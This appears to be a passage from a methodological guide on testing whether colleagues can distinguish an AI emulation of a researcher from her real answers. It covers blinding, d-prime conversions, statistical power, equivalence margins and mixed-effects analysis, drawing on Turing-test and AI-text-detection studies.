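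The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the change in readers' preferences to the loss of clichés and other typical features of AI writing. However, the three stylistic features they measured explained only about a quarter of the link between detection scores and the trained readers' choices of prompted text, so readers were probably reacting to other things too.

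The figures don't show how often readers could tell the AI from the author, because the AI was compared with another imitator and nobody asked readers to identify the AI. The instructions also supplied the content, so the models never had to predict what Han Kang would say. Fine-tuning could still help an emulation of a researcher by removing tells from its prose, so judges would rely more on the reasoning.

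### Rewriting both answers in one style

A more drastic remedy is to have an editor or another language model rewrite both answers in the same neutral prose. Suppose the researcher's answer begins, "I'd take the 12. Invented mistakes are what you use when you want to pass." The rewritten version might be, "The company should test the monitor on the 12 real mistakes, because invented ones may make it look better than it is." This keeps her recommendation and her reason but removes the bluntness her colleagues would recognise. It also weakens her claim by adding "may".

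Rewriting therefore changes the judges' task from deciding which answer she wrote to deciding which contains her ideas. An emulation that reasons like her but sounds like a chatbot would fail with the original answers and could do well with the rewritten ones. The rewritten version is probably the more useful test for a laboratory that wants her criticisms of a safety plan, but an emulation meant to draft her letters needs to pass with the originals.

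The experimenters can test both versions by giving half the judges the original answers and the other half the rewritten ones. If accuracy is 80% with the originals and 55% after rewriting, the judges probably recognized the emulation mostly by its prose. But splitting the judges halves the number of verdicts on each version, which leaves a researcher with eight suitable colleagues only four judges per version.

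The rewriting can also distort one set of answers more than the other. A language model might leave the emulation's text almost untouched because it already sounds neutral, but replace the researcher's odd idea with a familiar one. It might also repair a gap in the emulation's argument that a colleague would have noticed. Someone outside the project should compare each rewritten answer with the original. The researcher should confirm that her own answers still say what she meant, but she should not add anything to them.

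### Checking whether the blinding worked

Before the judges begin, someone who doesn't know the researcher can try to guess the source of each answer from its length, punctuation, names and dates alone. If they do much better than chance, the experimenters should find out why and fix it.

After the test, the experimenters can look for tells in the reasons and confidence ratings that judges gave with each verdict. Shi and colleagues sorted their participants' reasons into style, context and the flow of the conversation. Wellyanto and colleagues used 12 more detailed categories, but four researchers settled the coding by discussion, so we don't know how often they would have agreed independently. In an emulation test, two people should code the reasons separately before anyone sees which verdicts were right. Otherwise they might code the same reason as insight when the verdict was right and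 as a tell when it was wrong.

Suppose eight colleagues each judge 20 pairs, and the coders sort their main reasons like this:

| Main reason for the verdict | Trials | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tell, such as a first name | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| The researcher's personal style | 50 | 33 | 66% |
| Technical content | 50 | 34 | 68% |
| No clear reason | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| All trials | 160 | 112 | 70% |

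Without the trials decided by a tell, accuracy falls from 70% to 63%. The experimenters should report both figures, but the lower one isn't a reliable estimate of how the judges would have done without tells. Some judges who noticed the first name would have recognised the researcher's argument anyway. Other judges may have been influenced by the name without mentioning it. If one question contains an obvious tell, the experimenters should also report accuracy with that question removed for all judges.

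People can also be wrong about what helped them. In the Personal Imitation Game, five of the seven friends who mistook the AI for the author said they had relied on style. In the games between people, interrogators who were right reported an average confidence of 86%, compared with 72% for those who were wrong, but there was no detectable difference in the rounds with the AI. Confidence is therefore a weak guide to whether any single verdict is right. It is more useful for finding suspicious questions. If nearly all the judges were right and unusually sure on one question, its answers may contain a clue that nobody wrote down.

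## What does detection accuracy measure?

Detection accuracy depends on how many answers the judge sees at once, as well as how well he knows the researcher. With the same ability to recognise her answers, a colleague might classify 69% of answers correctly when he reads them one at a time, pick hers from a pair 76% of the time, and pick hers from a set of five 49% of the time. Experimenters can compare tests with different formats by converting each result to d-prime, a measure of how well a judge can distinguish the two kinds of answer.

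### One answer, two or five

Judging one answer at a time is closest to ordinary life, since a colleague who gets an email from the researcher has no second version to compare it with. The trouble is that the result depends on how suspicious he is. Suppose two colleagues read equal numbers of her answers and the emulation's, one by one:

| Colleague | Her answers called genuine | Emulation's answers called genuine | Overall accuracy |
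|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 50% | 16% | 67% |
| Trusting | 84% | 50% | 67% |

The two colleagues are equally accurate, but the suspicious one catches 84% of the emulation's answers and the trusting one catches 50%. A builder could choose the trusting colleague and announce that the emulation passed 50% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing that he accepted the researcher's own answers 84% of the time.

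Some judges answer "AI" so often that their detection rate is almost meaningless. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people and AI models tried to tell real photographs of faces from AI-generated ones. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of the AI images, while people caught 84.7%. But it recognised only 31.8% of the real photographs, while people recognised 85.7%, because it called most images AI.

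A pass rate near 50% can mislead in the other direction. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had participants talk to one partner for five minutes and say whether it was a person or a program. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, which looks like guessing, but they judged real people to be human 67% of the time, so they saw some difference.

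A forced choice between two answers largely solves this problem, because colleagues must pick exactly one as artificial, however suspicious or trusting they are. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave this as one reason for switching to a format with two partners. The other was that judges could compare the program with a real person instead of with their own idea of how people talk.

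A judge who sees answers in pairs may favour whichever comes first. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, asked more than 3,800 people to judge one pair each. Each pair contained two explanations of a character's behaviour in a short story, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. In the GPT-4 trials, people showed no systematic preference for either position, but GPT-4 strongly favoured the first answer when it judged the same pairs. If the researcher's answer comes first in exactly half the trials, a judge who always picks the first will score 50%. The bias then can't make the emulation look easy to detect, though it can hide some of a judge's real skill.

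Accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. Zhao and colleagues asked half the people to find the human's answer and half to find the AI's, which should be the same task. With GPT-5's answers, the paper's d-prime values correspond to roughly 65% accuracy for people looking for the AI and 55% for people looking for the human. An emulation test should therefore ask every judge the same question. "Which did she write?" is probably the better choice, since it directs attention to the researcher rather than to chatbots' habits.

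Adding more imitations, as in the Dennett experiment, makes a lucky guess less likely and gets more use out of each genuine answer, but judges have to read more for each verdict.

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, tested whether readers could tell its answers from people's on subjects such as medicine and finance. Their eight "experts" were frequent ChatGPT users, not specialists in those subjects. In English, the experts detected 81% of ChatGPT's answers when they saw one answer at a time and 90% when they saw pairs. In Chinese, the figures were 86% and 93%. Nine people who had never heard of ChatGPT judged only single answers, and detected 48% in English and 54% in Chinese.

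These figures cover only ChatGPT's answers, so they don't show how often the experts mistook a human's answer for AI. If the experts tended to say "AI", that could have raised the single-answer figures. The samples were also small, with about 30 questions per subject and two to five judges for each.

### How to calculate d-prime

D-prime assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of how much it sounds like the researcher, and that this impression can be scored on a scale. Scores vary within both groups, but the researcher's answers score higher on average than the emulation's. D-prime is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within each group. If d-prime is 0, the judge's impressions of the two groups are the same on average.

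For single answers, the formula is:

d′ = z(share of genuine answers called genuine) − z(share of emulated answers called genuine)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The suspicious colleague's d-prime is 0 − (−1) = 1, and the trusting one's is 1 − 0 = 1. They differ only in how much resemblance they require before accepting an answer, a threshold statisticians call the criterion. For the portraits, the same calculation gives a d-prime of about 2.1 for the human observers and 1.3 for Claude Opus 4.8, even though Claude caught more of the AI images.

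For pairs, the formula is:

accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

The function Φ reverses z, turning a position back into a percentage. The formula includes √2 because the judge compares two impressions that both vary, so their difference varies more than either does alone. With a d-prime of 1, accuracy is Φ(0.71), or 76%.

With more than two answers, the judge is right if the genuine one makes a stronger impression than every imitation. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, calculated the probability of this for M answers as:

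P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(M−1) dx

Here x is the strength of the impression that the genuine answer makes, and φ(x − d′) is how likely that strength is. The other term, Φ(x)^(M−1), is the chance that all the imitations make a weaker one. The formulas give these accuracies:

| D-prime | One answer, no lean either way | Two answers | Five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% | 33% |
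| 1 | 69% | 76% | 49% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 86% | 65% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% | 79% |

The experts in the ChatGPT comparison may therefore have found pairs easier without becoming more perceptive. If they recognised human answers as often as ChatGPT's, their single-answer scores of 81% and 86% would predict 89% and 94% in pairs. Guo and colleagues found 90% and 93%. The prediction is much less accurate for some subjects. On English questions about computer science concepts, with human answers from Wikipedia, the experts identified 61% of ChatGPT's answers singly but 97% in pairs. Perhaps they tended to accept any single answer that sounded like an encyclopedia as human.

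The single-answer and pair formulas require equal variance: the researcher's answers must vary as much around their average as the emulation's do around theirs. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) states the same condition when applying the same formula to AI models' decisions about when to act. An emulation could easily violate it by always sounding moderately like the researcher, while some of her own answers are unmistakably hers and others could be anyone's.

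Suppose the emulation's answers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while hers have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. A judge who accepts everything above 0 will accept 69% of hers and 50% of the emulation's, for a d-prime of 0.5. A stricter judge who accepts only answers above 2 will accept 31% of hers and 2% of the emulation's, for a d-prime of about 1.5. From the table, we would expect 64% accuracy in pairs for the first judge and 86% for the second, but both would score 67%.

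### Converting the IMPersona results

IMPersona, the chat experiment by Shi and colleagues with 114 participants and 12 targets, used the single-answer format. It tested eight kinds of model. Three were commercial models given a sample of the target's chats in the prompt, and five were fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1, a small open model.

Each three-minute chat started from one of 120 prompts. Some were on general topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others asked about the person's own life, such as a favourite holiday. The participant then rated the partner from 1 ("definitely AI") to 7 ("definitely human"). The experimenters balanced the order of the models and collected more than 1,000 conversations.

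| Partner | Chats | Judged to be the real person | D-prime | Expected accuracy in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real person | 285 | 70.5% | – | – |
| Best fine-tuned Llama | 108 | 44.4% | 0.68 | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 96 | 25.0% | 1.21 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 93 | 5.4% | 2.15 | 94% |

For the best model, z(70.5%) is 0.54 and z(44.4%) is −0.14, so d-prime is 0.68. Dividing by √2 gives 0.48, and Φ(0.48) is 68%. A friend comparing this model with the real person should therefore choose correctly about two times in three. If the same participants judged single chats, half with the model and half with the person, they would be right 63% of the time.

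The 68% is a prediction, since nobody in IMPersona saw a pair. Two live chats at once would also divide a judge's attention, which the formula doesn't account for. In the Personal Imitation Game, friends talked to both the author and his AI imitation and were right in 65% of rounds. That is close to the prediction, but with only 20 rounds the agreement could easily be luck.

The Dennett experts picked his answer out of five 51% of the time. In the table by Hacker and Ratcliff, this corresponds to a d-prime of 1.05, or 77% accuracy when choosing between two answers. By this measure, the experts could tell Dennett from GPT-3 more easily than the IMPersona participants could tell their friends from the best Llama, although the experts' raw accuracy was lower, at 51% against 68%. The experimenters had predicted 80%, which would have required a d-prime just over 2, or about 93% accuracy with two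 answers.

This conversion is less secure than the one for IMPersona. Anyone can repeat it with a function in R, but R Documentation's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice* says that the calculation requires independent alternatives. The conversion also treats all the imitations as equally good, but some of GPT-3's answers were much worse than others. If the experts could always reject two of the four imitations, they were choosing among three answers, and 51% corresponds to a d-prime of 0.59. They would then be right 66% of the time in a pair with one of the better imitations and nearly always in a pair with one of the bad ones.

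D-prime also depends on the judges, so an emulation doesn't have a single d-prime. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5's d-prime on pairs containing its own answers corresponded to about 84% accuracy at finding the human, while people were about 55% accurate. The paper doesn't divide by √2, so its d-prime values for pairs are larger than they would be on the scale used here.

### Accuracy well below chance

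Judges who choose correctly between two candidates much less than half the time have noticed a difference and misread it. In a 2025 experiment, Jones and Bergen had students and online workers talk to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then choose the person. One version of GPT-4.5 was told to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Judges took it for the human in 73% of 254 games, so they were right in 27%.

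They were therefore right 27% of the time, and would have been right 73% of the time if every verdict had been reversed. An accuracy of 27% gives a d-prime of √2 × z(27%), or −0.87. It is negative because the program seemed more human than the people did. Ignoring the sign, this difference is larger than the 0.68 between the best IMPersona model and the people it imitated.

Without the instructions about personality, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in only 36% of games, which gives a d-prime of about +0.5. With the instructions, the program seemed more human than the people it was compared with. An emulation of a researcher could likewise seem more like her than she does herself if its builders made it blunter than she is, or had it propose a cheap experiment in every answer.

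Jones and Bergen counted a program as passing unless judges chose it significantly less than half the time, so a program chosen 73% of the time passed. That makes sense when the aim is to be chosen as often as possible. But an emulation meant to be interchangeable with the researcher also fails if colleagues choose it much more than half the time, so the experimenters should test for departures from 50% in both directions.

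GPT-4's mistakes as a judge show how someone can misread a real clue. In the story experiment, its own answers tended to be longer than people's. When Zhao and colleagues asked it to find the AI's answer, it tended to pick the longer one and did better than chance. It also tended to pick the longer one when they asked it to find the human's answer, and did worse than chance.

Negative values can occur with single answers too. Students in the experiment by Rathi and colleagues judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human 78% of the time and judged real people to be human 58% of the time, which gives a d-prime of about −0.57.

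### What an average can hide

The same students caught ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 85% of the time and the best GPT-4 version only 22% of the time. They were responding to real differences in both cases, but their overall accuracy was 48.6%, which could be mistaken for guessing.

Differences between groups of judges can also average out. In the 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen, judges chose a version of Llama 3.1 over the real person in 56% of games, which was not significantly different from half. But the online workers chose it in 65% of games, significantly more than half, while the students chose it in 45%.

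In a small group, one colleague may account for nearly all the detection. Suppose eight colleagues judge 20 pairs each. Seven are guessing and get ten right on average, while the eighth gets 19. Together, the eight are right in 89 of 160 trials, or 56%, which is compatible with guessing. Yet a guesser would get at least 19 out of 20 only about once in 50,000 tests, and the chance that at least one of eight guessers would do so is about one in 6,000. If the eighth colleague hadn't already heard the answers from the researcher, the builders should read his reasons first, because he can see something that the others miss.

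Judges often differ widely in accuracy. Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, found that people distinguished human from AI texts better than chance on average, but varied substantially. People who used smartphones and social media more were more likely to mistake AI texts for human ones. They may have noticed less or been more trusting, and we can't tell which from the error rate on AI texts alone. In Milička and colleagues' experiment, several participants who received no feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they kept following a bad rule.

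If experimenters calculate d-prime for each judge, they need a correction for perfect scores, because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) adds 0.5 to the number of successes and 1 to the number of trials. For a colleague who gets all 20 pairs right, this gives 20.5 out of 21, or a d-prime of about 2.8.

With single answers, pooling the judges' responses before calculating d-prime can also make it too small. The suspicious and trusting colleagues each have a d-prime of 1, but together they accept 67% of the researcher's answers and 33% of the emulation's, which gives a d-prime of 0.88. The IMPersona figures pool participants in this way, so 0.68 may be a slight underestimate for a typical participant.

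Averaging over questions causes similar problems. If colleagues are right 80% of the time on ten questions and 20% of the time on another ten, their average is 50%. The Dennett experts identified his answer about the nature of the self 72% of the time, but his answer about robots 20%.

Milička and colleagues identified one cause of such reversals. They also asked participants which text in each pair was easier to read. When participants received no feedback, their odds of answering correctly were nearly eight times as high if they found the human's text easier than if they found the machine's easier. People seem to have assumed that the more readable text was human, which helped on some pairs and hurt on others. The overall accuracy of 55% doesn't show this difference between pairs. The experimenters should therefore also report accuracy for each question, and look closely at questions that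 most colleagues got wrong.

### What confidence ratings add

A rating records a participant's confidence as well as their verdict. IMPersona used a scale from "definitely AI" to "definitely human", on which the real people averaged 4.8 out of 7 and the best model 3.8. The gap was wider on general topics (4.4 against 3.2) than on personal ones (5.1 against 4.2), perhaps because the model could look up summaries of the person's past.

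Ratings of single answers can also predict how accurately a judge would compare answers in pairs. Suppose a colleague rates three of the researcher's answers 7, 5 and 4, and three of the emulation's 6, 4 and 2. Of the nine possible pairs, the researcher's answer has the higher rating in six and ties in one, which counts as half, so the total is 6.5 out of 9, or 72%. The colleague should be right about this often when shown the answers in pairs. This percentage is called the area under the ROC curve.

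Reversing the pair formula gives a d-prime of √2 × z(72%), or about 0.8. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this method to measure how well language models recognise AI texts, because the result doesn't depend on how readily a model labels a text "AI". Experimenters should calculate d-prime separately for each judge, since one colleague's 5 may mean the same as another's 6.

The ratings can also reveal unequal variance. The experimenters can calculate d-prime as if the judge had accepted everything rated 3 or higher, then 4 or higher, and so on. If the results rise or fall steadily, the two sets of answers probably don't vary equally, and a single d-prime would be misleading. This check takes many answers per judge, so it may not be possible with a colleague who reads only 20.

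When judges compare pairs of answers, they can also say how sure they are, on a scale from "certainly A" to "certainly B". Suppose two colleagues each get 12 out of 20 pairs right. One is unsure throughout. The other is certain about four pairs and gets all four right, along with eight of the remaining 16. Their accuracy is the same, but the second colleague may have recognised the researcher on four questions and guessed on the rest. Four correct verdicts could still be luck, so the experimenters should check whether other colleagues were also sure and right about those questions.

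## How many judges and questions does the test need?

If verdicts were independent, about 50 would be enough to show that colleagues who are right 70% of the time aren't guessing. For colleagues who are right 55% of the time, it would take nearly 800. A real test needs more, because a few colleagues all judge the same questions. Showing that colleagues are close to guessing is harder still.

### Counting independent trials

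Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size if it exists. Experimenters commonly aim for 80% power and a two-sided significance level of 5%. At that level, colleagues who were only guessing would produce a significant result, too high or too low, one time in 20. For a choice between two answers, the number of trials needed is roughly

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

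where p is the true detection accuracy. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Each multiplies the standard deviation of a single verdict, which is 0.5 for a guesser and √(p(1 − p)) for someone with accuracy p. If p is 60%, the top of the fraction is (0.98 + 0.41)², or about 1.94, and the bottom is 0.01, so the test needs 194 trials.

| True accuracy | Independent trials for 80% power |
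|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

Halving the distance between the judges' accuracy and 50% roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. The formula slightly underestimates that number, and a more exact calculation adds about 5 trials at 70% accuracy and 20 at 55%.

The Personal Imitation Game by Wellyanto and colleagues was far below these numbers, with 20 rounds, in which friends picked the real author 13 times. With that many rounds, a result is significant only if judges are right at least 15 times or at most five. If the friends' true accuracy was the observed 65%, the test had only about a 25% chance of reaching significance. For 80% power, their true accuracy would have to be about 80%.

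Showing five answers at a time instead of two would save few trials. For a judge with a d-prime of 0.5, the test needs about 100 pairs (200 answers) or 80 sets of five (400 answers).

### Why verdicts are not independent

Suppose one of 20 questions concerns a dataset that the researcher has complained about for years, and all 12 colleagues correctly pick her answer. Those 12 correct verdicts share one cause, the choice of topic. If the question had been about something else, all 12 colleagues might have had to guess. Similarly, one perceptive colleague can contribute 20 correct verdicts, and a different panel might not have included anyone as perceptive.

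With R judges who each answer all Q questions, the variance of average accuracy is

σ_J²/R + σ_Q²/Q + σ_E²/(RQ)

The first term contains the variance between judges, σ_J², and the second the variance between questions, σ_Q². The third contains the remaining variance in single verdicts, from sources such as luck or one colleague's special knowledge of one topic. The square root of the total is the standard error, which is how far the average would typically move if the experimenters repeated the test with new colleagues and new questions.

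Adding judges reduces the first and third terms but not the second. If a thousand colleagues were tested on the same 20 questions, the experimenters would know very precisely how well colleagues do on those 20, but would still be unsure how well they would do on another 20.

Clark made this argument in 1973 about experiments that use a sample of words to draw conclusions about language. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, report that psychologists still often average over the words or faces in an experiment and analyse only the differences between people. This produces too many false positives, which they think explains many failed replications. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated several common tests and found that in extreme cases the false-positive rate was at least ten times the intended one,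 so a test meant to have a 5% rate would have a rate of at least 50%.

The Personal Imitation Game had this problem too, because it tied each topic to a particular round. The 20 rounds between the author and the AI therefore all seem to have used the same imaginary emergency. Adding more friends could not have shown how the system would do on a different topic, although a live chat lets each pair discuss different aspects of the same one.

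An ordinary binomial test, which treats all the verdicts as independent, is valid only for checking whether any colleagues could tell any of these pairs apart. If none could, and the experimenters shuffled the order separately for each colleague, every verdict would be a fair coin toss, so a significant result shows that some colleagues could tell some pairs apart. It doesn't show that they could do so with new questions. The test also can't support a claim that average accuracy is close to 50%, because it makes the average look more precise than it is.

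### A worked design

Suppose 12 colleagues each judge the same 20 pairs, which gives 240 verdicts. Assume that true accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.08 across judges and 0.12 across questions. If the average is 50%, about two thirds of judges would have a true accuracy between 42% and 58%, and about two thirds of questions would have one between 38% and 62%.

The variance of a single verdict at 50% accuracy is 0.25. Subtracting 0.0064 for judges and 0.0144 for questions leaves 0.2292, so the three terms are:

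| Source | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 0.0064 / 12 | 0.00053 |
| Questions | 0.0144 / 20 | 0.00072 |
| Everything else | 0.2292 / 240 | 0.00096 |
| Total | | 0.00221 |

The standard error is the square root of 0.00221, or 0.047. Treating the verdicts as independent would give √(0.25/240), or 0.032. The 240 verdicts therefore carry about as much information as 113 independent ones.

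With the larger standard error, a significant result takes 143 correct verdicts out of 240, rather than the 136 that would be enough if the verdicts were independent. If true accuracy is 60%, the design has about 57% power, whereas a calculation that assumed independence would give 88%. The design reaches 80% power only when true accuracy is about 63%.

A similar correction could weaken the evidence in *Individual Turing Test* that friends preferred the real replies. Their preference over the best imitation had a one-sided p-value of 0.006. If the true variance was twice as large, roughly as in the worked design, the p-value would be about 0.04. The strangers' opposite preference had a p-value of about 0.00000005, which would still be very small after the same correction.

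### Checking the assumptions against the Dennett data

The assumed standard deviations matter a lot, and the Dennett experiment is one of the few sources for checking them. Expert accuracy was 80%, 76%, 72%, 64%, 32% and 20% on six of the questions, and averaged 41% on the other four. These figures have a standard deviation of at least 0.205. Some of that is chance, because there were only 25 experts per question, and subtracting it leaves a standard deviation between questions of about 0.19.

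The experts' scores out of ten had a standard deviation of 2.16, or 0.216 as a share of the questions. Ten questions are too few to measure one person's accuracy well, so chance accounts for more of this spread than it would in a longer test. Without the chance variation, the standard deviation between judges is about 0.17.

These figures are for choices among five answers, where accuracy ranges from 20% for guessing to 100%. With two answers it ranges only from 50% to 100%, so a simple conversion is to multiply the figures by 0.5/0.8. This gives 0.12 for questions, the same as in the worked design, and 0.10 for judges, a little higher than the assumed 0.08. Converting through d-prime gives slightly larger values.

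This agreement is reassuring, but ten questions about one philosopher can't show what is normal for a working scientist. Tells also make questions differ more. The figure for questions falls from 0.12 to about 0.09 without the two questions where Dennett's use of first names helped identify him. Removing tells would therefore make a test more precise as well as fairer.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues based their significance tests only on the variation between experts, which gives a standard error of 4.3 percentage points for the average accuracy of 51%. Including the variation between questions raises the standard error to about 7 points and gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 65%. This interval still excludes both the 20% expected from guessing and the 80% the experimenters predicted.

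### Showing that accuracy is close to chance

A result that isn't significantly different from 50% doesn't show that accuracy is 50%. The 13 correct verdicts in 20 rounds are compatible with both guessing and 75% accuracy. To claim that colleagues are close to guessing, the experimenters need an equivalence test.

To show that judges' accuracy is close to chance, the experimenters first choose an equivalence margin, the largest departure from 50% that they will treat as negligible. With a margin of 10 points, they have to rule out an accuracy of 40% or less and an accuracy of 60% or more. They do this with two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, and claim equivalence only if both are significant. They can reach the same decision more easily by calculating a 90% confidence interval and checking whether all of it lies between 40% and 60%. The lower limit matters because accuracy well below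 50% is also a sign that judges can tell the two sets of answers apart.

If the verdicts are independent and true accuracy is exactly 50%, the number of trials needed for 80% power is

n = 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / m²

where m is the margin. The 1.645 is for a one-sided test at 5%. The 1.282 allows a 10% chance of failing at each end of the range, which adds up to the 20% chance of failure that 80% power permits. A margin of 10 points needs about 214 trials, and a margin of 5 points needs about 856. If true accuracy is 52%, the 214 trials give only 73% power, so experimenters who expect a good but imperfect emulation should plan for more.

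With the 10-point margin, the worked design has only about 37% power to show equivalence. Its 90% interval extends 7.7 points on either side of the observed accuracy, so equivalence requires an accuracy between 47.7% and 52.3%, or 115 to 125 correct verdicts out of 240. If 143 or more verdicts are correct, the colleagues are significantly better than chance. A count from 126 to 142 shows neither a difference nor equivalence. This design could never show equivalence with a 5-point margin, because the interval would be too wide even if exactly half the verdicts were correct.

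In a very large test, a result can be both significantly different from chance and statistically equivalent to it. If colleagues were right in 5,200 of 10,000 independent trials, they would almost certainly be doing better than chance, but by so little that most people would ignore it. A small test is much more likely to establish neither a difference from chance nor equivalence to it.

### Adding judges or adding questions

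*Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, a general psychology paper, compares fields that give many people a few trials each with fields that give a few people many trials, and concludes that using more people gives the most power. But *Power contours* (2021) explains that the number of trials matters particularly when each person's results vary much more than people differ from one another. That is true of an emulation test, where every verdict is either right or wrong. Under the worked assumptions, one colleague's verdicts have a standard deviation of about 0.5 around their average, while the standard deviation of colleagues' averages is only 0.08.

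The table applies the same assumptions to several designs. Its last column gives the power to show equivalence within 10 percentage points when true accuracy is 50%.

| Judges | Questions in total | Questions per judge | Worth in independent trials | Power to detect 60% accuracy | Power to show equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 20 | 85 | 45% | 16% |
| 8 | 40 | 40 | 133 | 64% | 49% |
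| 12 | 20 | 20 | 113 | 57% | 37% |
| 12 | 60 | 20 | 145 | 67% | 55% |
| 12 | 40 | 40 | 182 | 77% | 71% |
| 24 | 20 | 20 | 171 | 74% | 67% |
| 16 | 40 | 40 | 224 | 85% | 82% |

Doubling the questions helps slightly more than doubling the judges, and it is usually easier than finding another 12 people who know the researcher well. It does mean more work for her and the existing judges. With 40 pairs of answers averaging 150 words each, every judge has to compare 12,000 words carefully, which will probably take two or three sessions.

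The 60-question design doesn't give judges more to read, because each sees a different selection of 20. In the extreme version, no two judges would see the same question. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a blog post about Clark's argument, confirms that an ordinary analysis gives correct results when every participant has their own items. With 12 colleagues, that would require the researcher to answer 240 questions, so some overlap is unavoidable.

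Having more judges than questions can also make the result look more precise than it is. Even if an unlimited number of colleagues judged the same 20 pairs, the standard error would still be 0.027, and the power to detect a true accuracy of 55% would never exceed about 46%.

If a researcher has only eight suitable colleagues and all of them take part, the experimenters can leave out the judge term, as long as they want a conclusion about only those eight people. In the worked design, with 12 judges and 20 questions, leaving it out would raise the power to show equivalence from 37% to about 58%. The experimenters would still need the question term, because people will keep asking the emulation new questions.

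Adding comparison conditions and reporting results separately quickly reduces the test's statistical power. If 40 questions are divided among five kinds of rival answer, 12 judges give only 96 verdicts on emulation pairs. Those verdicts carry about as much information as 76 independent ones, which gives 41% power to detect an accuracy of 60% and 8% power to show equivalence. Comparing the emulation with a human impersonator takes even more data. Distinguishing 60% accuracy in one condition from 50% in the other would need about 390 independent trials in each, although using the same judges for both removes some of the variation.

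If the experimenters instead divide 20 questions among three grades of novelty, each grade gets about seven. With 12 judges, the 95% interval for each grade would extend roughly 14 points either way, so the test could detect only very large differences between grades.

### Choosing an equivalence margin

One way to judge a margin is to assume that colleagues either recognise the researcher's answer with certainty or guess. An accuracy of 60% then means they recognise one pair in five and guess correctly on half of the rest. An accuracy of 55% means they recognise one in ten. A group that consults an emulation for informal suggestions might accept one in five, but even one in ten may be too many for a laboratory that plans to present the output as what the researcher would have said.

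The comparison conditions can also help set the margin. If colleagues in a pilot picked the researcher over her former student 70% of the time, a 10-point margin would require the emulation to be harder to detect than the student, who spent years in her group. If they detected a deliberately poor imitation only 62% of the time, a 15-point margin would be too wide, because the poor imitation could pass.

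A margin of 15 points would allow colleagues to be right up to 65% of the time, and a colleague with 65% accuracy is clearly noticing something. The worked design would detect that accuracy about 90% of the time. The best IMPersona model clearly fell short of the real people, and its predicted accuracy in pairs was only three points higher. Builders, especially in small groups, may still prefer the 15-point margin because it gives the same design about 88% power to show equivalence.

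A 5-point margin would be more convincing, but most researchers couldn't run a test large enough to support it. Under the worked assumptions, 60 judges would need about 100 questions each. Twelve judges would be too few for a conclusion about colleagues in general, however many questions the test had, because the judge term alone would be too large. If a group can't recruit enough people for a margin it would defend, it should report the confidence interval and not claim equivalence.

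### Analysing the verdicts

A mixed-effects model estimates average accuracy while allowing judges and questions to differ. Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, recommends such models over the older practice of running one test across participants and another across items. He also recommends logistic versions for data that are simply right or wrong. For an emulation test, the model is

log-odds of a correct verdict = β + judge's deviation + question's deviation

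The log-odds are 0 when accuracy is 50%, so testing for detection means testing whether β is 0. An accuracy of 60% has log-odds of about 0.41, and a 10-point margin therefore runs from −0.41 to 0.41. The model needs a table with one row per verdict, which for the worked design means 240 rows, each with a judge, a question and a result. In the statistical language R, the lme4 package fits it with one line:

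`glmer(correct ~ 1 + (1 | judge) + (1 | question), family = binomial)`

The model also estimates how much the questions differ, which helps reveal opposite results on different questions that cancel out in the average. But it can't separate a colleague's special knowledge of one question from luck, because each colleague judges each question only once. Judd and colleagues describe the same limitation in other designs without repeated observations.

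With only six or eight judges, the software may estimate the variance between them as zero, which makes the standard error too small. Before collecting data, the experimenters should run their planned analysis on simulated results. For the worked design, they would draw 12 random judge deviations and 20 random question deviations, add each pair to an average accuracy, and use the resulting probabilities to generate 240 right or wrong verdicts. Repeating this a few thousand times with the average set at 50% shows how often the analysis wrongly reports detection. Setting it at 60% gives the power. The simulations should also include larger differences between questions, in case 0.12 is too low.

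A Bayesian analysis is more direct because it estimates how probable each level of accuracy is, given the data. Suppose judges were right in 13 of 20 independent rounds. Someone who considered every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely before the test should now give a 34% probability to an accuracy between 40% and 60%, and a 65% probability to one above 60%. These probabilities describe the uncertainty better than "not significant" does.

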